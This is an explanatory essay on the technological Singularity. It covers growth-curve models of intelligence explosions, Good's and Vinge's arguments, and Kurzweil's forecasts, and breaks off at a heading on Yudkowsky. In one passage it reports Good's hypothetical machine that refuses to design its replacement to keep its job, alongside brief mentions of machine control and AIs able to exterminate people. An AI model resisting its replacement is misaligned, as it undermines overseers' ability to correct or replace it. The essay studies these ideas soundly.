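# What "the Singularity" Means, and the Case Against an Imminent Intelligence Explosion

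## Singularities, growth curves and feedback loops: the ideas needed

The technological singularity, or simply the Singularity, is a hypothetical future period in which artificial intelligence overtakes human intelligence and technology changes extremely fast. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on the risks of AI, lists several definitions, which variously emphasize the pace of change, machines improving machines, and the difficulty of predicting what far smarter minds would do. Most of the current debate is about machines improving machines. AI systems already do part of the work of building new AI systems. If they come to do nearly all of it, progress could keep accelerating, stay steady, or slow down because each advance is harder than the last.

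METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and published its findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had climbed about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. People still direct the research. This near-doubling fits any of the three answers, since it could come from a one-off lift from good tools or from the first months of a runaway.

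### The terms

The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from an argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and those could design better ones again. An intelligence explosion is a loop of this kind, in which each step comes faster or goes further than the one before. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, instead define it as AI speeding up AI progress so much that advances which would have taken years arrive within months or less. They concede that turning this into a precise test is still future work.

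Recursive self-improvement, the wider term, means AI systems doing the work that produces better AI systems. Ord applies it to everything from people getting a little help from AI to full automation, including cases where the gains soon fade. The Indian Express reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its successor with no human involvement. Recursive self-improvement is already happening by Ord's definition but not by the newspaper's, and this difference causes a fair amount of misunderstanding. The wide sense is more useful because it leaves open whether the feedback loop leads to runaway growth.

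A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A "hard" or "fast" takeoff lasts days to months, while a "soft" or "slow" one lasts years or decades. AISafety.info points out that a hard takeoff doesn't require self-improvement, since ordinary work by human researchers might produce a big enough jump on its own. Self-improvement also doesn't have to make takeoff fast. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, predicted a slow takeoff while thinking an intelligence explosion very likely.

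### Singular points and black holes

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or has no defined value. For example, 1/x equals 10 at x = 0.1, 100 at x = 0.01 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at x = 0. On a graph, the curve climbs ever more steeply as x shrinks toward zero, but never touches the vertical line at zero, which is called a vertical asymptote. If the horizontal axis shows time, the asymptote falls on a specific date.

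Physicists use "singularity" in a related sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes a spacetime singularity as a breakdown in spacetime, which many regard as an end or "edge" of spacetime. The familiar example is the one at the centre of a black hole. The event horizon lies some way out from the centre and is the boundary from behind which no signal can reach an outside observer. People often confuse the horizon with the singularity, and physicists once had trouble with them too. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at the horizon, and Ord recounts that it took decades to establish that this was an artefact of the coordinates. No change of coordinates removes the singularity at the centre.

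Futurists have borrowed the word from both fields. A forecast in which some measure of technology goes to infinity on a given date uses the mathematical sense. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the word for a point past which nobody can see, which is closer to a black hole's event horizon than to the singularity behind it.

### Three shapes of growth

Let I stand for the intelligence of the best AI system, and suppose that such systems do all the research that goes into their successors. The speed at which I rises then depends on I itself. The simplest equation with that property is

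dI/dt = c × I^p

The left side is the rate at which intelligence increases. The constant c sets the overall pace, and the exponent p determines how strongly the rate depends on current intelligence. When intelligence doubles, the rate doubles if p = 1, less than doubles if p is below 1, and more than doubles if p is above 1.

Here is what happens if I starts at 1 and c is 0.1 per year.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
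|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | no value (infinite at year 10) |
| 100 | 36 | 22,026 | no value |

The doubling times explain the table. At p = 0.5, the first doubling takes 8.3 years, the second 11.7 and the third 16.6. Growth is slower than exponential, and the percentage growth rate keeps falling, but growth never stops and the level still reaches 36 times its starting value in a century.

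At p = 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years. This is exponential growth, and it has no singular point, because I is finite at every date. The place where an exponential curve seems to turn vertical depends on how much time the chart covers. If a chart of the p = 1 column ends at year 50, the bend seems to come around year 40, but extending the chart to year 100 moves the bend to around year 90 and makes the curve look flat at year 40.

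At p = 2 the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5, and the next 1.25. The sum 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … never exceeds 10, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years and the curve has a vertical asymptote at year 10. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Ord retells a concrete version that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985. In it, human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, until programs running on those computers take over the engineering. The first doubling after that still takes two years, but it also makes the programs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and the speed becomes infinite after four years.

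Any p above 1 produces such a date, but it may be far off. Starting from I = 1, the date is 1/((p − 1) × c). With c still at 0.1, that is year 100 for a p of 1.1 and year 1,000 for a p of 1.01. Early growth also looks much like a plain exponential. At p = 1.1, intelligence reaches 2.87 in year 10, against 2.72 for the exponential. By year 50 the figures are 1,024 and 148. Ord warns that measurements of intelligence are so rough that, near the borderline between the two kinds of growth, it would be extremely hard to tell which is under way.

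Much of the dispute is therefore about the size of p. Ramez Naam, a technologist who has argued against a runaway since 2014, approaches the question using a difficulty exponent, k, which measures how steeply the effort of building a mind rises with its intelligence. Researchers who borrow from economics estimate the returns to research, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In their model, if r is above 1, so is p.

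Steady growth looks like the odd case here because it needs p to be exactly 1, a condition economists call a knife-edge. In the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model, steady progress instead comes from an exponentially growing number of people, which makes up for ideas getting harder to find. For AI, the question is what happens once the research itself produces the growing workforce.

### Why nobody expects infinity

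In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) revisit this prediction in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a month before that date, and note that world population remains finite. The hyperbola described a very long stretch of history well, but it no longer fits because population growth peaked as a rate in the 1960s and has slowed since.

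People who model intelligence explosions interpret the infinities in their models the same way. Chan and colleagues say that their equation breaks down in the limit, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity. So the fact that nothing real can become infinite is a weak objection to an intelligence explosion. The important question is how far the curve rises before it bends. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above today's level, a hyperbola might fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capability.

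Ord adds another limit, which comes from the loop itself. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real AI development goes in rounds: researchers design a model, train it, and use it to help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Suppose every round takes at least some fixed minimum, say a week. Then only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so intelligence is finite on every date, however much each round adds. Li and colleagues prove a matching result for continuous models in which improvements take effect after a fixed delay. A vertical asymptote requires rounds that shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year and so on meet this condition because they add up to two years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and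 so on don't, because their total grows without limit.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the length of a round can get anywhere near zero. Training runs alone can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. But growth can still be very fast without an asymptote. Suppose every round of a loop takes three months and adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after fifteen months. This growth is faster than any exponential, but there is no date at which the level becomes infinite. The equation with a single exponent p leaves out this possibility.

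Ord finds a less extreme course plausible. Progress starts as an exponential at human speed, steepens while AI shortens the rounds, settles into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and then levels off. He also points out that faster progress could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve stayed the same. At ten times the present pace, a decade of AI progress would happen every year.

### When it starts and how long it lasts

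Forecasts of the Singularity tend to conflate when a takeoff begins with how long it lasts.

Chan and colleagues calculate how long successive doublings of software quality would take once AI systems do all AI research, but not when that point would arrive. They use values from earlier estimates that amount to a p of 1.39, at which each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, about 17 months in, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes around five weeks.

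Li and colleagues calculate that the same equation reaches infinity at 19 months. That is only two months after the tenfold mark, which is a good reason to distrust the equation near its end. If the 4.5 months describes the growth rate on the first day instead of the time the first doubling takes, it reaches infinity at 16.65 months. They stress that such figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They also study a version in which improvements arrive at random moments, which gives a spread of dates instead of a single one. Even an observer who knew every parameter would stay just as uncertain about the remaining time, relative to its length, until the end.

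Scenarios combine an onset date with a duration. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published in April 2025, summarises one in which coding agents speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The onset is 2027 and the duration is well under a year. A reader could accept that duration but put the onset decades later, or accept the onset but expect the rest to take twenty years. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, was revising the onset when he moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes that revision and complains that people give "timelines" to quite different milestones. He adds that self-improvement has no single starting moment, though he finds it useful to speak of a point where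 it has clearly begun in earnest.

A takeoff could begin soon and still be slow, so it helps to separate evidence about its onset from evidence about its duration. Signs that AI systems can handle longer and harder research tasks are mostly relevant to the onset, while signs that research gets harder as it advances are mostly relevant to the duration and to whether there is a runaway at all.

### What "intelligence" has to mean

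In the growth equation, I means the ability to do AI research, the only ability that feeds back into the loop. Skill at chess or poetry does not improve the next system unless it also helps to build AI. Runaway growth in I would therefore not necessarily bring runaway growth in other abilities. Chan and colleagues allow for systems that are superhuman in some scientific fields but poor at other tasks, such as handling physical objects.

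In many recent models, I stands for efficiency, meaning how many human-level researchers a given stock of chips can run. Ord calls the result a labour explosion because it produces more workers of the same quality. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on improving its own intelligence. Whether many average researchers can replace one brilliant one is a separate question.

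AI progress has no natural unit, so somebody has to choose a scale for measuring it. Ord gives the example of chess, where Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. A chess program that gains a steady number of Elo points per year is improving linearly in Elo but exponentially on the more basic measure. The value of p also depends on the scale, and a claim that AI progress is "only linear" or "exponential" means little unless the scale is stated.

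A vertical asymptote depends less on the choice of scale. If I goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does too on the same date. This fails only when one scale has a maximum and the other doesn't. For example, a machine that stops making mistakes has an infinite average time between failures, but its reliability is 100%, which is finite. Ord considers METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that an AI completes at a stated success rate, to be roughly this kind of measure. An infinite time horizon would mean that a system does the kinds of task in METR's test perfectly at any length. The system could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and it needn't be a superintelligence.

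## From von Neumann to Vinge: the Singularity as the arrival of superhuman minds

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped create game theory and modern computing, usually gets the credit for first applying the word "singularity" to the future of technology. The evidence is one sentence in *John von Neumann* (1958), a memorial article that his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote for the American Mathematical Society after von Neumann died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about technology progressing ever faster and changing how people live, so that history seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue in the form we know.

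Ulam gave no date for the conversation and reported it in his own words, although he quoted von Neumann directly one sentence earlier. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his first draft as "written in haste". The exact wording is therefore weak evidence of what von Neumann meant. In mathematics, a function behaves more erratically near an essential singularity than 1/x does near zero. For example, e^(1/x) is about 22,026 at x = 0.1 but about 0.000045 at x = −0.1. As x approaches zero, the function grows without limit on the positive side and shrinks toward zero on the negative side. Von Neumann may have meant something this specific, or he may have been joking. Ulam remembered him making ironic comments about history in mathematical language.

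The remark was about technology and ways of life in general. Ulam didn't connect it to thinking machines, even though von Neumann spent his last years on a theory of automata. Later retellings have added to it. Long Now's *The Singularity* (2004), a summary of a talk by the novelist Bruce Sterling, has von Neumann predicting change "beyond social control or even comprehension". Ulam's sentence includes neither idea.

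### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good supplied the machines, though he didn't use the word. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) came out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, and most of it is about how brains store and recall meaning. The famous argument takes up only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
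2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

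Good's definition requires an ultraintelligent machine to excel at designing machines. A machine that surpassed everyone at chess, law and medicine but was a mediocre engineer would not qualify. Critics can therefore only question whether an ultraintelligent machine is possible and what would follow if it were.

The first step of the loop is fairly convincing. If people can design the first machine, and it is a far better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work. Later steps need an extra assumption, because each machine has to improve on a better design than its predecessor did. Suppose the first machine has an intelligence of 1 on some scale and each improvement is half the size of the last, so that the sequence runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 2. An explosion requires the improvements to stay large and keep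 arriving quickly, and Good's premises don't guarantee either.

Good made one guess about how much harder it would be to build an ultraintelligent machine than a human-level one. In August 1962 B. V. Bowden had said on British television that building a machine with human intelligence was pointless, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a human-level machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He gave no calculation for this. If the cost were instead a thousand times higher, Bowden's point would be much harder to dismiss, and the explosion would need far more resources to get started.

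He also considered a machine that refuses to design its replacement because it doesn't want to lose its job, an idea he took from a science fiction story. He answered that such a machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. The loop can therefore continue without separate successors, as long as the machine can improve the part of itself that does the designing.

The condition about docility belongs to the fifth step, not the fourth. Good expected the explosion whether or not the machine was docile, and docility only determined whether people could safely leave the inventing to it. He took the risk seriously. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested valuing the machine at a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". But he added that "the sign is uncertain", because the human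 race might become redundant.

Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but some of his engineering guesses hold up today. He expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network, trained partly by reinforcement and fluent in ordinary language. He declined to guess how later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would be designing them, and he expected society to change in an "unimaginable" way. He thus touched on the idea that people can't foresee what superior minds will do, but only in passing.

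### Vinge joins the word to the machines

Vernor Vinge made that idea central. He used the word "singularity" in an opinion column in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, ten years before his better-known paper. According to Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*, Vinge argued in the column that once people create intelligences greater than their own, the world will go through a transition resembling "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* dates the column to January 1993, but Vinge's own reference lists give 1983.

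Vinge's limit on foresight is closer to a black hole's event horizon than to the singularity at its centre. He discussed the choice of word in 1998, after the economist Robin Hanson invited comments on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). In a message that Hanson forwarded to a mailing list, Vinge agreed that "horizon" would be the better word for a person who became superhuman and went through the change. He still preferred "singularity" because people had crossed technological horizons before and adapted, while he expected this change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human.

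Vinge set out the full case in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. His paper there, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He quoted Ulam's sentence and noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress". For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would just get more technical riches than they could absorb. A century of extremely fast invention by ordinary humans would not be a Singularity by his definition, though it might be by von Neumann's or by the later one from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which stresses the pace of change.

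Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence, starting with AI. Large computer networks might also "wake up" together with their users. Connections between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman. Finally, biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The first three routes depend on better hardware.

Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than building an AI from nothing, because human evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He proposed allowing human-computer teams in chess tournaments, and suggested that even a brain link carrying 100 bits per second would help stroke patients. He had hoped this route would also be safer, but became unsure because amplified individuals might form a "rather sinister elite" and would still have the competitive instincts that humans evolved.

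### Why the steps should get shorter

Good had argued that machines would design better machines, and Vinge added a reason to expect each step to take less time than the one before. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try out each variation in the real world. Humans can imagine the results of an action before taking it, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Minds that run such mental simulations at much higher speeds should be faster still. If they used this ability to create even more intelligent minds, those would arrive "on a still-shorter time scale".

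This is a good reason to expect a jump in speed, but a weaker one to expect the speed to keep rising. A mind that thinks ten times faster than its designers might finish a ten-year design project in one year. The next project will take less than a year only if the new mind's speed has grown by a larger factor than the project's difficulty. Vinge didn't estimate how quickly the difficulty rises. His argument also works best for research that consists of thinking, and less well for engineering that requires building a prototype and waiting for the result, because that test has to happen in the world rather than in a mind.

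Vinge called the process an "exponential runaway", but if each step multiplies intelligence by the same factor and takes less time than the last, growth is faster than exponential. He later explained, in slides for a talk to computer professionals (*Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*), that his singularity was "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". He took from mathematics the idea of a place where the rules change, and from physics the idea that what lies beyond is harder to know.

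Vinge based his dates mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising results within thirty years. To avoid a deadline that could be postponed forever, Vinge named calendar years, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He attached no probability to this window, which has four years left.

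The window covers only the onset of the takeoff. Vinge expected the rest to go faster than any earlier technical revolution, and asked what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" later. By 2005 he was less definite about the speed, and considered a soft takeoff as well as a hard one. He thought a soft takeoff might leave time to plan and build good relations with the new minds.

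### Two claims in one definition

Vinge's 1993 paper describes the "essence" of the Singularity first as superhumanity and, a few pages later, as the "intellectual runaway". He had good reason to think the two would arrive together, but they are different things. Superhumanity supports the claim that people can't predict what minds better than theirs will do, while the runaway supports the claim that such minds will build their successors faster and faster. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later assigned these claims to separate schools of thought about the Singularity.

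Suppose engineers build a mind as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, and it needs twenty years to design a slightly better one. The next design takes thirty years and the one after that forty-five. Each improvement takes longer than the last, so there is no intelligence explosion, but people might still be unable to predict what the first mind will invent, want or do next week. In this case the first claim is true and the second is false.

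Conversely, a runaway could happen without producing anything that humans couldn't in principle understand. Vinge called a human-like mind that runs very fast "weakly superhuman", and a mind of a better kind "strongly superhuman". He suggested that running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years might never produce a human insight. Suppose thousands of weakly superhuman engineers redesigned their own chips, so that each generation thought twice as fast as the last and took half as long to develop. This would be a runaway, and people would struggle to keep up. But human engineers would eventually have reached the same kind of designs, and a patient human could read and follow them.

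Other definitions split along the same line. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. His definition doesn't include unpredictability. By contrast, Vinge's summary of his view for the 1998 discussion started from two points: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result if technical progress continues for another few years, and that the progress it brings would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He didn't mention speed in either. Hanson, exasperated, complained in a message quoted in Michael Lorrey's (1998) reply that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

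The two claims can even conflict. Saying that superhuman minds will quickly build successors is a prediction about their behavior. If they are completely unpredictable, they might lose interest in the project or decide that rivals are a bad idea. Vinge made such predictions freely. At a talk in 2007, according to Long Now (2007), he suggested that AIs would be wise enough to keep humanity around as a backup. Asked how long the dangerous period would last in which AIs were smart enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to spare them, he answered, "About four hours." He may have been joking, but he could hardly have given even a rough estimate if he thought such minds were completely unpredictable.

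The milder wording of 1998 avoids the conflict, because "less understandable" allows some predictions. A weak chess player facing a grandmaster can't predict the moves but can predict the result. Similarly, people might correctly expect superhuman minds to do research well without knowing what they will discover. But the milder wording also weakens the claim, making the future hard to predict rather than impossible, so people can again reason about how fast a takeoff would go. Anyone who argues for or against a runaway has to assume at least that much predictability.

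### What Vinge expected if it never came

Vinge also considered how he might be wrong. In the 1993 paper he cited the mathematician Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, well-known critics of the idea that machines could think. He gave more space to a disagreement about hardware at a workshop in August 1992. Most participants thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which could leave those computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, closing a thousandfold gap takes about 20 years and closing a ten-billionfold gap takes about 66.

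In Vinge's pessimistic case, the doubling would not last that long. Better chips are harder to design, so at some point hardware can only keep improving if machines take over part of the design work. If nobody could automate that work, performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would have very powerful computers that never "woke up", and might look back on the period as both a golden age and the end of progress.

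In the 2005 talk, Vinge still described a long period of exponential growth in hardware. He now treated the levelling-off as a scenario for the future, "Legacy Software Forever", and blamed it more on software. Programmers might find that they can't manage complexity beyond a certain limit. He offered a half-serious law, "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If a thousandfold improvement in hardware makes the best possible software better by some amount, the same gain again takes another thousandfold improvement, or a millionfold in all. Exponential growth in hardware would then produce only linear progress in software.

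Two years later, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he explained how such a failure could spread. Ambitious software projects collapse so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop asking for faster chips because nobody can write programs that make use of them, and manufacturers slow development. Moore's Law fails even though engineers have hit no physical barrier. Research on new materials then stagnates, partly because it relied on each new generation of computers. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 wandering retirement homes and asking where the Singularity was.

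He sketched three long-term futures that might follow. The first was a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, possibly ending in catastrophe. The second was a peaceful golden age with a smaller and richer population, and the third was a repeating cycle in which disasters knock civilization down and it recovers. He found the cycle much more plausible than the golden age. But he told the audience he still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. By his definition, events beyond it were as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm", so he could say little about them at a seminar on long-term thinking.

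In all these accounts of failure, the loop never starts because nobody builds a mind that can take over the design work. The signs Vinge told people to watch for, such as abandoned software projects and stalled progress in chips, point to that kind of failure. They would not help anyone spot a different kind, in which superhuman minds do arrive but find it slow and difficult to improve on themselves.

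## Kurzweil's Singularity and the looser uses of the word since

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on text and speech recognition, did more than anyone else to popularise the Singularity. He uses the word for a period of extremely fast technological change, whereas Vinge used it for the arrival of superhuman minds. Kurzweil thinks progress follows a curve regular enough for people to predict when this period will come.

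### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls this regularity the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued for it roughly as follows:

1. Each stage of an evolutionary process supplies better methods for creating the next stage.
2. The rate of progress therefore grows exponentially.
3. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, so the growth rate itself also rises exponentially.
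4. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limit. Engineers then switch to a fundamentally different method, and growth continues.
5. Technology is a continuation of biological evolution, so the law covers both.

The best evidence comes from computing. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers across the twentieth century. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the last part of that period. Earlier machines used mechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes and then separate transistors, and performance kept rising through these four technologies and chips. It also rose faster over time, doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil expected Moore's Law to end by 2019 and another technology to take over.

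*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* rejects this picture, arguing that there are no true exponentials, only S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. Kurzweil already accepts that each technology levels off. His law requires a new S-curve to start whenever an old one flattens. Five technologies in a row are decent evidence that this can happen repeatedly, but they don't guarantee a sixth.

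In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) extended the argument to the whole history of life. He plotted the time between major events, which fell from two billion years (between the origin of life and cells) to fourteen years (between the personal computer and the World Wide Web). To show that he hadn't just picked convenient events, he combined fifteen lists by other people and found the same trend.

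Kurzweil concluded that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A rate that doubles smoothly every ten years gives about 14,800. His figure matches a calculation that applies each decade's final rate to the whole decade: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. The larger problem is that nobody has a unit for measuring a "year of progress".

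Even the "double" exponential growth of step 3 has no vertical asymptote. Suppose computers double in speed once in the first decade, twice in the second, four times in the third, and so on. After fifty years they have doubled 31 times and are about two billion times as fast, but their speed is finite on every date, unlike in Solomonoff's example. Kurzweil agrees that his growth rates stay finite, but he thinks they will become so high that people without enhanced brains will experience a "rupture" in history.

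Kurzweil blames most disagreement on what he calls the "intuitive linear" view, the assumption that the current pace will continue. In 1990, biochemists had spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many doubted that the project could finish in fifteen years. It would have taken ten thousand years at a constant pace, but less than fourteen if output doubled every year.

The law also requires progress to be predictable even though individual inventions aren't. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, explained this by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics reliably predict the behaviour of the whole gas. The comparison is reasonable for an industry with thousands of competing projects, but less so if one project could change how all the others work, as an AI that took over research would.

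### Why 2045?

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. In the question-and-answer piece, he predicted that machines would match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, but he called this "just the precursor". They would then redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles, and the Singularity would come when unenhanced people could no longer follow. He set the date at 2045, predicting that the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

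One objection is that an exponential curve has no special date. Kurzweil wrote that current trends were beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", after which they would become explosive, but where the curve seems to bend depends on where the chart ends. The blogger amitp raised this objection in *Singularity is near* (2005), ten pages into reading Kurzweil's book, and wondered why hardly anyone else had.

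Kurzweil has moved the bend in the curve over the years. In 2001 he used the image of a chessboard on which each square holds twice as many grains of rice as the last, and placed computing just past the middle of the board, where the quantities become alarming. In 2005 he wrote that the trends were approaching the knee of the curve. In his 2024 book, he wrote that the world had entered "the sharply steepening part" in the early 2020s.

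Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, made a related criticism of the milestone charts in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006). These charts show time before the present on a logarithmic scale, so the span from 10 to 100 years ago is as wide as the span from 100 million to a billion years ago. Kelly argued that any such chart appears to head for a singularity at the present, whatever year it is drawn. Kurzweil's *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) replied that the word refers to a black hole's event horizon, where densities are finite, and not to a point of infinity. This answers the complaint about infinity but doesn't explain the date. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* points out that exponential growth is common and doesn't make a quantity special. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles every 23 years without reaching a singularity.

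Exponential growth can still reach an important level on a definite date. Kurzweil describes a man whose lake has lily pads that double every few days. They cover less than 1% of the lake when he leaves on holiday, and seven doublings later they have covered all of it and killed his fish. That day is important because of the size of the lake rather than the shape of the curve. Kurzweil therefore needs a level of computing power that is important for some reason other than the curve, as covering the whole lake is.

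AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how Kurzweil chose a date for the Singularity. He estimated that all living human brains combined perform about 10^26 calculations per second. He projected that in the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world would spend about $10^12 a year on computing, so new machines would add 10^26 calculations per second every year, as much as all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, and a year's spending would buy a billion times the computing power of all human brains.

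AI Impacts asks why the Singularity should come when machine intelligence is a billion times that of the whole human race, and not in the early 2030s, when it would match the human race. Kurzweil thought the earlier expansion wouldn't be profound enough, but it's hard to see why. Matching the human race is a more natural threshold than exceeding it a billionfold, which is just a round number.

The calculation also depends on growth continuing to speed up. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 in about thirteen years takes thirty doublings, or roughly one every five months. But Kurzweil reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005, which works out to a doubling every sixteen months over about eighteen years. Yearly doubling would have given a factor of about 260,000. At sixteen months per doubling, thirty doublings take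 forty years, which moves the billionfold level from the mid-2040s to the early 2070s.

Kurzweil's 2024 chart of computing prices since 1939 shows a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth. The two books may not compare exactly the same machines, and higher spending or better software could close part of the gap. Still, on his own figures, step 3 of the law no longer seems to hold for the price of computing, though he wrote that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

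### Merging with the machines

In Kurzweil's 2024 definition, nanotechnology will connect human brains to layers of artificial neurons in the cloud, giving people millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. "This event is what I mean by the Singularity," he wrote. He expects the first such connections in the 2030s and the millions-fold expansion by 2045. In 2005 he also predicted a merger, but he defined the Singularity by the pace of change. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes an intermediate version, in which people multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. In 2024 he reduced the expansion to millions-fold but kept the 2045 date.

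If machines redesigned themselves faster and faster without anyone connecting a brain to them, that would be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense but wouldn't meet Kurzweil's 2024 definition of the Singularity. Unlike Vinge, Kurzweil expects people to improve their own thinking quickly enough to adapt.

The newer definition depends on biology and nanotechnology, where his forecasts have been weaker than in AI. Since 1999 he has predicted that by 2029 an AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges can't tell it from a person in a text conversation. Many observers once dismissed this date, and AI experts surveyed in 2018 still put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060. By May 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus agreed with him. But his forecasts in biology and nanotechnology were much too early. In 2005 he expected medicine to be able to overcome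 most major diseases in the 2010s, and researchers to have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. A merger needs detailed knowledge of the brain and tiny devices that work safely inside it, so his success with AI gives only limited support to his 2045 date.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

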